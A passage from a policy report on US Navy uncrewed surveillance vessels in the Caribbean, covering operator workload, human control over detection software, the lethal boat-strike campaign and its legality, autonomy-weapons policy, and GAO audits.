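| Ten-minute inspection every hour | 50 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Among fishing boats at night | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A pilot with 20 vessels in calm water would have no spare time, because the formula adds vessels until every gap is filled. The last column allows for earlier studies, cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), which found that people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

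The result also depends heavily on the choice of *NT*. If a vessel needs a new task only once a week, and setting it takes half an hour, the formula gives 337 vessels per pilot. No pilot could watch that many, because a vessel that needs no new orders for a week may still meet a tanker within ten minutes.

Two vessels can need help at once even when the pilot's average workload is manageable. Ten vessels in calm water is only half the fan-out. But if each needs attention for 3 minutes in every 60, at times unrelated to the others, at least two will need the pilot at once about 9 per cent of the time, or two hours a day. Problems at sea are also often related. A squall can fill several radars with clutter, and a fishing fleet can surround a whole line of vessels within an hour.

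When several vessels need the pilot at once, the last may get help too late. In the collision example, the Voyager's radar detected the unlit fishing boat at 3 nautical miles, nearly 14 minutes before the closest approach. If four Voyagers met such a boat at the same moment and their software failed to turn them, the pilot would have to handle them one at a time. At four minutes to understand each case and complete the turn, the fourth Voyager's turn would be completed after 16 minutes, about two minutes after its closest approach.

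| Order in the queue | Turn takes effect at minute | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.67 |
| Second | 8 | 0.46 |
| Third | 12 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 16 | 0.16, before the turn |

Only the first vessel keeps the half-mile distance that the example treated as safe. A pilot with four vessels would therefore fail to keep three of them at that distance, even though four is well within the calm-water limit.

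Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, *WT*, to the formula:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A three-minute wait per intervention cuts the calm-water capacity from 20 vessels to 10. One study tested the effect of such delays in a simulation where one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences. Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and by 36 per cent even when highly automated software left the operator to deal only with exceptions. The delays came mainly from operators not realising that an aircraft needed them, rather than from aircraft queuing for attention.

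Researchers disagree about whether the original formula overestimates how many robots one person can manage. Based on mathematics and simulation, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out, and that the order in which a person serves the robots matters. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found the older models overly optimistic across three experiments. One reason is that neglect time depends on both what a robot can do alone and how a person chooses to divide their attention. Perkins's result is the safer guide for staffing a control room, because a good schedule helps only if the pilot knows which vessels are in trouble.

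When an operator takes direct control of one vessel, someone else has to monitor the rest. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated road vehicles, cites the question of how many extra operators a takeover requires, up to one for every remaining vehicle. It also describes a proposed control centre with separate people as coordinator and remote driver. Saildrone's mission controllers might be able to share out vessels in this way, but the company does not publish its staffing for busy nights.

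### Attention, trust and false alarms

Most watches are quiet, which can make it hard to stay alert. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15 per cent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. A pilot's eight-hour shift is four times as long, though it includes other work that may help the pilot stay alert. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* lists boredom among the problems of remote ship operators, along with the loss of "ship sense", which includes feeling the vessel move.

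*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual alerts, touch alerts and a combination of the two for people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles during rare hazards. Touch alerts, with or without visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual alerts alone and did not add to workload. A pilot with several screens might also benefit from a vibrating alert, although a 5-knot boat gives much more time to react than a car or an aircraft.

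Studies with real vessels are still small. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), researchers asked five people to override a research vessel during a sea trial in a sheltered harbour basin. They also asked experts to imagine captaining ten ferries, one of which had a fault, and recorded their comments on awareness, workload and trust. Such interviews can reveal a confusing display, but five people are too few to show how often a tired captain would miss an alarm.

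Analysts face a different difficulty, because they can trust the software too much or too little. With the illustrative classifier used earlier, an analyst who rejected every flag would be right 98 per cent of the time. That classifier raises one correct flag every two and a half days on average, so an analyst who worked the pilots' hours would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in a four-day spell. Analysts might naturally start dismissing flags quickly.

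Over-reliance is harder for the analyst to notice, because someone sees the mistake when the software wrongly flags a fishing boat, but a smuggler it fails to flag never reaches the analyst's queue. An analyst can therefore be rightly annoyed by false alarms and still rely far too heavily on the software to find smugglers. The AI tools that Aiken wanted would reduce the workload but make this problem worse, unless someone regularly reviews a random sample of the contacts that the software discarded.

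An experiment lasting a few hours can compare two displays or show that a second alarm delays the response to the first. It is a poor guide to how pilots perform in the fifth month of a deployment, when they may have stood more than 70 shifts with little happening. Participants also know that something will probably go wrong, because researchers need enough events to count. But experienced pilots may learn how a vessel behaves in ways that participants can't. Saildrone could use its own logs to investigate how performance changes, by comparing the time from alarm to first command across hours of the shift and months of the deployment.

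### What changes during a deployment

Aiken said that keeping vessels at sea for "six, eight, nine months" had "really challenged" the fleet to reconsider where and how it used them (Eckstein, 2024, *How US Navy experiments could get drones beyond spying and into battle*). The vessels cause some of the difficulty, but the people, software and surroundings also change during a deployment.

With three shifts a day, pilots hand over a vessel about 540 times in 180 days. At each handover, they could lose track of a weak radar or a temporary speed limit. Written logs are the usual control, and Saildrone, at least as company policy, requires its pilots to keep mission logs and follow "passdown" procedures. The Navy has not published an equivalent procedure for its watch floor. A shared display on which both teams can mark a contact would also help. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*,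 a review of research on remote crews, reports that interactive displays can improve shared awareness and shorten response times compared with passive ones.

Software may need an update long before a vessel returns to port. If an update raised the share of innocent boats flagged from 5 to 7 per cent, analysts would have about 40 per cent more flags to review. Engineers should run each new version on recorded encounters, install it on one vessel first, and keep the old version ready. The announcements of Windward Stack and Southern Spear do not mention such retesting, but press releases rarely would, so the omission does not show that nobody does it. Having many systems adds to the work. Captain Jonathan Williams, 4th Fleet's director of technology and innovation, said the Navy has more command-and-control platforms than it needs, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Should Consolidate Command-And-Control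 Platforms For Unmanned Vessels, Official Says*.

Salt, fouling and wear gradually weaken the sensors, and an analyst who sees fewer contacts may conclude that traffic has dropped. Tests with a cooperating boat would distinguish weaker sensors from lighter traffic. For example, the boat could pass the Voyager ten times at a distance where a healthy radar detects it 80 per cent of the time. If the Navy treats five or fewer detections as a failure, it will catch a radar whose detection rate has fallen to 40 per cent about five times in six, and will wrongly fail a healthy one about 3 per cent of the time. The nearest public example is the Key West test that U.S. 4th Fleet announced in 2023, and there is no public evidence that such tests are repeated regularly.

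Traffic also changes with the season. An alert rule that works in a quiet month may flag many fishing boats when the catch moves. To limit this, supervisors can compare each month's alerts with those from the same month a year earlier and adjust the rules before the season begins. The fleet has some of the necessary data, since the Navy secretary said in a 2024 speech that it was using the vessels to map patterns of behaviour and common trafficking routes (reported by Eckstein). It is not publicly known whether anyone has used those maps to revise the alert rules.

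Temporary permissions that become routine are the least visible change. An officer might let a vessel work closer to a shipping lane for one operation, or let analysts forward urgent contacts without a second review. If nothing goes wrong, the next watch treats the exception as normal practice. If the permission has an expiry date, anyone who wants to keep it has to renew it and give a reason. Saildrone's task order has an end date, but it applies to the whole service, not to individual permissions. 4th Fleet may well use expiry dates in its orders, which are not public. The risk of exceptions becoming routine is real in a programme that began as an experiment in 2023 and has continued since.

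### What a person on the watch floor can control

A person on the watch floor has meaningful control only if they can see what the system is doing, understand when it may be wrong, and stop it before the harm occurs. The time they have to do this depends on the decision. The table uses the report's earlier examples of the unlit fishing boat and the 25-knot go-fast.

| Decision | What the person must see and understand | What they must be able to stop | Time available |
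|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the fishing boat (pilot) | Its track, the likely error and other traffic nearby | A wrong turn, or the failure to turn | About 7 minutes for a new turn to take effect |
| Matching the go-fast to a target (watch floor) | The image, the track's history and JIATF South's description | A report that names the wrong boat | 18 to 40 minutes before the Voyager loses contact |
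| Withdrawing the report (watch floor) | Any new evidence, and who has received the report | The boarding | 66 minutes after the cutter sets off |

In the collision case, the pilot is on the loop. Seven minutes is enough time for an alert pilot to respond with a working link and no other problem to handle, but not if two other alarms are ahead in the queue. During a link failure, the pilot has no control of the vessel.

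A person on the watch floor apparently must approve each identification before anyone acts on it. Sardiello's account of the October 2025 seizure supports this for one case. The Navy has not disclosed how long the identification took, what the team could see, or how often watchstanders reject a contact that the software has flagged. A person who sees only a label and a score has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

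Stopping may also involve more people than the decision did. A watchstander who wants a Voyager to turn away probably has to ask a Saildrone pilot to do it. Withdrawing a report means reaching everyone who received it and confirming that they have stopped. The deadline depends on whether the recipients are about to board the boat or attack it, because a crew boarded by mistake can still be released after a late correction, but a strike can't be undone. The FLEX exercise that Archer described included both boarding and attack.

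Trinque told the senators that combining crewed and uncrewed vessels keeps the accountability of command at sea. The public evidence makes this plausible for sending a cutter after a boat that sailors have identified, but does not prove it for the faster decisions. The Navy could test the claim by secretly adding false contacts to the analysts' queue, and by ordering unannounced stops and timing how long the vessel or cutter takes to respond. Thirty successful stops in a row would show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent, so the drills would have to continue throughout the deployment.

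## When surveillance can lead to lethal force

Since September 2025, US forces have destroyed some suspected smuggling boats from the air, usually killing everyone aboard, while the Coast Guard and its partners have stopped and searched others. After the first strike, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that US forces had blown up the boat on the president's orders rather than interdict it. A surveillance vessel's report could support either a search or a strike, so a wrong report can now do far more harm than when the Voyagers began work in 2023.

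### The strikes so far

By 30 November 2026 the strikes had killed at least 246 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The most recent strike killed six people on a go-fast boat in the Caribbean. SOUTHCOM said "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat was trafficking drugs, and released a video of the explosion. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) notes that SOUTHCOM did not identify the dead or say whether the boat was carrying drugs.

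Published totals are hard to reconcile. Barrett gave 66 disclosed strikes and at least 196 deaths as of 22 June 2026. In late August, The Maritime Executive gave 68 strikes and an estimated 227 deaths. The two strikes announced in between killed six people, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. military strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean kills six*, so the rest of the difference must come from how sources count deaths. Some tallies include 17 people who are missing and presumed dead. HeadTopics also cites an AP count of at least 240 deaths in more than 70 strikes as of late October.

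The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people and remains the most disputed. A source told CBS News that two of them survived the first explosion and were trying to climb back onto the boat when US forces hit it again. Officials confirmed to CBS that the attacking aircraft was painted like a civilian plane.

SOUTHCOM rarely explains how it identified a boat, but it gave more detail than usual after attacking three boats on 30 December 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats* (2025), it said the boats were on a known smuggling route, had transferred suspected narcotics between them, and were travelling in formation. Fishing boats use the same waters, transfer their catch at sea and sometimes travel together. The identification therefore depended on whether observers could tell what the boats had transferred,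 and SOUTHCOM did not say how they could tell.

### Have uncrewed vessels helped to choose targets?

No public evidence shows that data from a USV contributed to any strike. The closest official statements are general and do not connect a particular vessel to a particular attack. According to The Maritime Executive, SOUTHCOM has adopted uncrewed systems for "target identification and tracking". A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that its Autonomous Warfare Command would use autonomous systems "to increase lethality, domain awareness and build partner capabilities".

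The question is still reasonable because SOUTHCOM is in charge of JIATF South and the 4th Fleet as well as Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere, which carried out the November strike. According to Saildrone, several headquarters can see the Voyagers' contacts on a shared map, and The Maritime Executive reports that JIATF South cooperates with SOUTHCOM in its effort to capture smugglers. Data collected on a contact for a boarding could reach the people who plan strikes without anyone moving a vessel or changing a contract.

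On 16 October 2025, a Voyager helped a Navy ship seize cocaine, and US forces attacked another vessel in the Caribbean the same day. Two of that vessel's crew survived and returned to their home countries. The date alone does not show that the two operations shared any information.

A Voyager is poorly suited to guiding a weapon. A crew about to attack needs to watch the target until the weapon hits, but in the earlier timing example the Voyager kept contact with a 25-knot boat for only 18 to 40 minutes, and a patrol aircraft took 45 minutes to arrive. Once there, an aircraft's crew can watch the target without help. If a Voyager contributed to an attack, the crew more likely used its detections to decide where to look.

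Uncrewed vessels could also have contributed to the strikes indirectly. In 2024 the Navy secretary said that the fleet was using them to map common trafficking routes, and SOUTHCOM cites "known" or "established" routes in most of its strike announcements. If those maps helped define the routes, months of surveillance may affect which boats look suspicious, even boats that no Voyager ever detected. The Pentagon could say whether this happens without disclosing any sensor's range.

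### One mistaken track, two endings

Suppose an informant says that a go-fast will leave a certain beach tonight. Twenty boats pass through the area, and a Voyager's software flags one that is running without AIS at 25 knots. It is a fishing boat going home after passing part of its catch to a larger vessel. With the classifier used earlier, and one smuggler among the 20 boats, a flag is correct only 49 per cent of the time. Staff on the watch floor mistake the fishing boat for the one in the tip and ask for an aircraft.

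The aircraft's crew film fuel drums and a tarpaulin, and confirm the identification. If the crew make errors at the same rates as the classifier but independently of it, the chance that a boat passing both checks is a smuggler rises to 94 per cent. A third independent check would raise it to more than 99 per cent. But the crew's judgement is not independent of the classifier if they have been told to expect a smuggler.

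In a boarding, the next check is a physical search. The cutter arrives at minute 91, and the boarding team find nets, ice and fish under the tarpaulin. The fishermen lose several hours, and if they fled, a helicopter crew may also have shot out their engines. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the owner of a foreign ship is due compensation if the suspicion that led to the boarding was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify that suspicion. The analysts also learn from the team's report that they were wrong, so they can change the alert rule.

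A commander ordering a strike has to rely on what sensors and informants have already supplied. The strike sinks the cargo and kills the people who could have explained suspicious details such as a tarpaulin. If the boat was misidentified, the command still records a successful attack on a trafficker unless wreckage or a survivor turns up, and analysts keep using the rule that produced the error. Coast Guard crews searched the 212 boats they interdicted and found no contraband on 41 of them. SOUTHCOM has published no comparable figure for the boats it destroyed.

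Perhaps the military demands much better evidence for a strike than the Coast Guard does for a boarding. "Confirmed intelligence" could mean intercepted calls and hours of video as well as a radar track. Even so, small error rates add up. If each identification were 99 per cent reliable, the chance of at least one mistake in 70 strikes would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ = 0.51

or about even. At the rate in the Coast Guard's letter, where 24 of 212 boats had apparently committed no federal offence, about 28 of the 246 dead would have been on such boats. That assumes equally careful selection and equal crew sizes, and some of the 24 crews may have thrown drugs overboard, so it is only a rough comparison. Better selection would lower the number, but the public has no means of checking by how much.

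### The Ecuadorian fishermen's claim

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, the crew of the fishing boat La Negra Francisca Duarte II say that Ecuador's navy boarded and inspected their boat off the Galápagos Islands on 17 March and cleared them. They say that within hours, two small drones carrying explosives set the boat on fire. Rios, in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*, reports that everyone survived, some with serious injuries. The Rio Times' *Ecuador Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike* (2026) adds that two men were severely burned.

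The crew say US personnel held them for about 24 hours, hooded and with their hands tied. They then spent seven days on a Salvadoran ship and some time at a migrant facility in El Salvador. Common Dreams' *Ecuadorian Fishers Who Survived 'Manifestly Unlawful' US Boat Strikes Sue Trump Admin* reports that the detention lasted several weeks, but The Rio Times reports that all the men were home by the end of March, so a shorter stay is more likely.

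These are allegations. The Defense Department has denied involvement, and the United States has acknowledged other attacks but not this one. The crew's American lawyer, Dan Kovalik, says he has proof that at least one of the drones was American. Another fishing crew filmed the empty boat burning, but the footage does not show who caused the fire. Rios describes two other unexplained cases that year. One boat disappeared in January, and another Ecuadorian crew reported an almost identical attack on 26 March.

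If the claim is true, Ecuador's inspection had already shown the suspicion to be wrong, but the result either did not reach the people who launched the drones or did not change their minds. A shared track number would help with the first problem, because officers could attach the inspection result to the track so that every headquarters following the boat would see it.

### Armed conflict or unlawful killing

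The Trump administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations. In a notice to Congress in October 2025, it called this a non-international armed conflict, the legal term for a war between a state and an organised armed group. In such a war, soldiers may attack the other side's fighters without first trying to arrest them. The administration also says the strikes are self-defence, because the cartels' drugs kill large numbers of Americans.

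That position has some support in earlier American practice. For two decades, the United States fought Al-Qaeda as a party to an armed conflict, even though the group was not a state. US forces also bombed drug laboratories in Afghanistan and oil tankers in Syria, on the theory that the proceeds funded armed groups. On this view, a boat carrying cocaine is a source of enemy funds. In addition, interdiction stops only some of the cargo, partly because there are too few ships.

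Critics reject the claim that the state is in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. International courts recognise a non-international armed conflict only when there is an organised armed group and the violence between it and the state is intense or prolonged. Selling drugs causes deaths, but it is not an armed attack on the buyers. Designating a group as a terrorist organisation lets the government freeze its assets and prosecute its supporters, but does not in itself authorise military force. Outside an armed conflict, the people on the boats would be criminal suspects with a right to trial, and human rights law would permit officers to kill them only when it is unavoidable to protect life.

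Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, concluded in September 2026 that the strikes were unlawful and plausibly amounted to crimes against humanity. He counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August, according to a Task & Purpose report relayed by Freedom Bunker. CBS News reports that some Democratic lawmakers and military legal scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings. The fishermen argue in their complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, that there is "no actual armed conflict that could justify the use of military force".

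Even if the administration's premise is accepted, some attacks might still be unlawful. The law of armed conflict protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and a man paid to steer one boat to Central America may never have joined an armed group. The law also forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting, so the second attack of September 2025 troubled even some lawyers who had not opposed the campaign as a whole. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress reply that the two survivors may still have been taking part in the fighting. Members of Congress have asked for the unedited video, which could show what the men were doing.

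President Trump says the strikes reduce the drug supply and fatal overdoses. Critics point out that the fentanyl behind many of those deaths usually comes overland from Mexico, so sinking boats in the Caribbean does little to stop it. Cocaine also kills Americans, which partly answers this criticism. Reducing overdoses would strengthen the policy case for the strikes, but the legal argument depends on whether there is an armed conflict.

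### Courts, Congress and allies

Two cases could test these arguments in US courts. In January 2026, relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadian men killed on 14 October 2025, sued in Massachusetts under the Death on the High Seas Act, which allows families to claim damages for wrongful deaths at sea. The Ecuadorian fishermen sued in Pittsburgh (Flores Franco v. United States), seeking damages and an order halting the strikes.

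Both groups first face the hard question of whether a court can hear their claims. A person can sue the US government only where it has consented, and the fishermen rely on the consent in admiralty law. The Rio Times expects the government to argue that military action and foreign policy are matters for the president and Congress. A judge who agreed could dismiss the case without deciding whether anyone identified the boat correctly. As of 21 November, the fishermen's case had no known hearing date.

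Congress has not stopped the campaign. In 2025 the Senate twice rejected resolutions to limit the president's authority to attack suspected drug boats or Venezuela. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith will chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed the Senate one. A chair can call hearings and demand records, including those showing which sensors tracked a boat before an attack. Ending the campaign by law would be harder, because the president could veto the bill.

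Some allies have reportedly limited what they share. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. Rubio called the report false. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing with US agencies that same month, but his government soon said cooperation would continue. Partners were still contributing to arrests in autumn 2026, when the Colombian Navy gave French forces the tip that led to a seizure.

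Any such limits would make uncrewed surveillance less effective, because nearly all the boats that the software flags are innocent unless a tip narrows the search. If a partner withholds a tip because it fears the tip will lead to a strike, a boarding also becomes less likely. JIATF South could offer to use a partner's information only for arrests, but the partner would have to trust that the restriction would stay with the data as it passed between headquarters.

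In September 2026, Rubio said in Peru that Washington would seek regional allies' approval for attacks. He also said that the military would "still blow up ships if need be", so their approval is preferred but not required.

### What the Pentagon's autonomy directive covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the armed services to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. The services must also test the hardware and software realistically, train operators, and give them clear ways to switch functions on and off.

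The directive treats autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differently. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and prioritise targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals.

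Directive 3000.09 does not cover a Voyager because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Suppose a Voyager's software flags a boat, an analyst forwards the contact, and the crew of an armed aircraft attack the boat an hour later. The aircraft's weapons have to meet the department's rules, but the directive does not require anyone to test how often the Voyager's software mistakes a fishing boat for a go-fast. On an armed drone, the same software would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive's definition of such weapons includes "cuing potential targets to operators".

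*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this boundary is out of date. It proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, argues for tighter definitions within the existing directive.

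Even under the wider definition, a chain that included a Voyager would probably count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review if a person still chose each target. The definition would improve testing and record-keeping, because the department would have to check the detection software under realistic conditions and make its data sources auditable. Applying these duties to every sensor in the fleet would be expensive, so a narrower rule could apply them only when a commander intends to use a sensor's output for an attack.

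The directive's wording on errors also has a gap. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. It is debatable whether this includes an attack on a boat that a commander chose in the mistaken belief that it carried cocaine, because the weapon would have worked as planned and hit the intended target.

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect people if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's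 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No revised text has become public, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

The right to stop a foreign boat on the high seas belongs mainly to warships. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline.

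On a strict reading, an uncrewed boat fails the last condition. The states that agreed the text in 1982 assumed there would be people on board, and they gave warships special powers because an officer on the spot could judge what to do. A remote commander may have only a blurred picture of the scene, or no link to the boat at all.

Those who favour a broader reading rely on the rule's purpose. States wanted every warship to have a responsible officer and a disciplined crew so that private raiders could not claim the same powers. Sailors who control a vessel from a naval base are under the same discipline as sailors aboard, and Article 29 does not specify where the crew must be. This argument is good when naval personnel supervise the vessel closely, but weaker when the vessel acts alone for hours after its link fails.

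The Voyagers in the Caribbean would not qualify on either reading. Saildrone owns them and its civilian pilots operate them, so they do not belong to the armed forces or have a military crew. The case would be stronger for a Corsair that the Navy owned and sailors controlled.

Article 110 extends the right of visit beyond warships to other ships and aircraft that a government has authorised and clearly marked. The greater obstacle for a USV is the visit itself, since the article provides for sending a boat under an officer's command to check the suspect vessel's documents, followed if necessary by an examination on board. A USV could hail a boat through a loudspeaker and film the response, but it has no crew to check the papers or search the hold. For now, its practical role is to help a crewed ship's officers establish reasonable grounds for suspicion.

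A vessel's legal status also affects its protection from seizure. On the high seas, warships are immune from other states' jurisdiction, and so are ships that a state owns or operates solely for non-commercial government service. The Explorers that Iran seized in 2022 were US government property, so the United States could claim immunity for them without calling them warships. The claim is less certain for a vessel that a company owns and operates under a Navy contract.

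The administration's claim of armed conflict makes it more important whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship. In wars between states, the traditional rule allows only warships and military aircraft to carry out attacks at sea, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a conflict with a cartel. A one-way attack boat avoids much of this problem if it is treated as a munition, like a torpedo, but a reusable vessel that fires missiles and returns to port looks more like a ship.

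### Armed vessels in SOUTHCOM's area

SOUTHCOM's commander, General Francis Donovan, has said that autonomous systems are "taking the fight to the enemy", according to a summary of his October interview with Breaking Defense in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). As an example, the summary says he wants a surveillance drone designed for rivers, to learn how traffickers move drugs along them and hide the places where they build smuggling vessels. This example does not show whether he wants such craft to carry weapons.

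No public report describes an armed USV working in SOUTHCOM's area, but the same manufacturers' vessels have carried or delivered weapons elsewhere. On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs, the model that now helps patrol Panamanian waters, hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command called the attack the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). The Corsair is 24 feet long and can carry 1,000 pounds for more than 1,000 nautical miles, so the same hull could carry explosives instead of surveillance equipment.

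A vessel of the same model had rescued two US Army aviators from the sea off Oman a month earlier. On 30 December 2025, after a strike, SOUTHCOM left four people in the water and called the Coast Guard, which later suspended its search. A USV on station nearby could reach survivors before a cutter, though it could do little for someone too badly hurt to climb aboard.

Saildrone's vessels have also moved towards armed use. *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a Surveyor, a larger model than the Voyager, fired two missiles during the RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. Saildrone and Lockheed Martin had begun the project in October 2025, so it took them less than a year to arm a seabed-mapping vessel with missiles. Nobody has announced a plan to arm the Voyager.

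If SOUTHCOM armed a long-dwell vessel, the exclusion for unarmed platforms would no longer apply, and the 2023 rules would require the Navy to test the detection software as part of a weapon. The Navy could still avoid the senior review by having an operator select each target, but that operator might be looking at the same few pixels that now lead to a request for a cutter.

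## Auditing the programmes and measuring their worth

No independent body appears to have published a review of the 4th Fleet's uncrewed patrols. The closest substitutes are two GAO audits of the Navy's robotics work as a whole, which deal mostly with how the Navy buys uncrewed vessels.

### Two audits, four years apart

For *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022), GAO reviewed documents on four prototype projects for medium and large vessels. The Navy expected to spend $4.3 billion on 21 vehicles over five years, but its estimate left out the software and data storage they would need. GAO made seven recommendations, including a full cost estimate, a master schedule, and clear criteria for deciding when a prototype is ready to buy. The Navy generally agreed. In September 2024, GAO still listed five as open and a sixth as partly addressed. It had closed the seventh, which called for a single portfolio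 of surface and undersea vehicles, because the technology had spread so widely through the Navy that the advice might now be too narrow.

GAO recommended that the Navy set measures of progress for its uncrewed vessels as a group. The recommendation is still open and bears directly on the Caribbean patrols. The Navy asked GAO to drop it because it overlapped with others, but GAO refused. GAO found that, as of September 2024, the Navy had no metrics for the vessels' collective performance, although it was buying and testing more of them.

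The second audit ran from January 2023 to March 2025. The auditors interviewed more than 200 defence officials, read the Navy's plans and guidance, and visited the warfare centres and squadrons that do most of the testing. They finished a classified report on 31 March 2025. GAO published the unclassified summary, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), on 15 June 2026.

Its main finding is that senior officers had recognised for over a decade that the Navy needed a different structure for robotic systems, but they kept leaving their posts and their successors changed the priorities. Meanwhile the Navy continued to plan and pay for aircraft, ships and submarines separately. Uncrewed vessels competed for money with destroyers and aircraft carriers, and usually lost. Separate funding also holds back technology that several kinds of craft could share. Software that recognises a low-profile vessel,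 for instance, would be useful on a Voyager, a drone aircraft and a cutter, so no single programme has much reason to pay for it.

GAO also criticised how the Navy develops its largest uncrewed vessels. The Navy fixed the requirements at the start, which led to long delays and left little room to adapt. Leading companies instead build a version, test it with users and revise the requirements.

GAO recommended that the Navy decide how to manage robotic systems as one portfolio with consistent leadership. It also recommended that, once that structure exists, the Navy plan around capabilities, such as finding small boats, instead of particular platforms, and develop those capabilities in repeated steps. Its third recommendation was to define who is responsible for what, since officials had complained of confusion. The Navy agreed orally in March 2025 but sent no formal letter. In June 2026,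 GAO listed all three as open on its recommendations page but noted that recent changes might help meet them.

GAO also suggested that Congress change a 2021 law that required the Navy to choose its lead buyer of autonomous technology from among its existing programme executive officers. GAO thought the job needed someone with more authority. Congress repealed the requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

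These findings are well supported, but they give little evidence of whether the Voyagers catch smugglers. GAO set out partly to assess how far the Navy's experiments were meeting operational needs, but its public version reports only that they were helping the Navy to refine its concepts and plan future purchases. The fieldwork also ended before the seizure of October 2025, and the 4th Fleet avoided much of the trouble that GAO describes by hiring a service instead of waiting for a procurement programme. That got vessels to sea quickly, but a hired service can escape the tests and cost estimates required of a programme.

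### A year of new offices

In December 2025 the Navy created a single acquisition office for robotic and autonomous systems to bring together 47 programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The Navy removed the office's head, Rebecca Gassler, after eight months, as Barrett reported in August in *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026). Less than two months earlier, GAO had named leadership turnover as a cause of the Navy's slow progress.

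The Navy then put a "direct reporting portfolio manager" in charge, an official who answers directly to the service's top civilians. Christopher Miller took the post in an acting capacity along with Gassler's old one, and reports to William Toti, who is performing the duties of under secretary of the Navy. MeriTalk's *Acting Navy Secretary Taps Christopher Miller to Lead Robotics, Autonomy Portfolio* reports that Miller received both appointments on 13 October. The Navy has also set up a centre near Norfolk, Virginia, to test uncrewed systems and work out tactics for them.

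The Pentagon was reorganising at the same time. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that, at the start of July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems across all the services. This office took over supervision of several existing bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit. On 30 September, Hegseth announced AUTOWARCOM, the national command for autonomous warfare, and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it.

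AUTOWARCOM does not yet exist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the money to start the command is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

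### Who answers for a vessel in the Caribbean

| Task | Who does it | Who they report to |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the search for smugglers | JIATF South | SOUTHCOM |
| Running the Voyager patrols | 4th Fleet | SOUTHCOM |
| Using SOUTHCOM's other uncrewed systems | SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command | SOUTHCOM |
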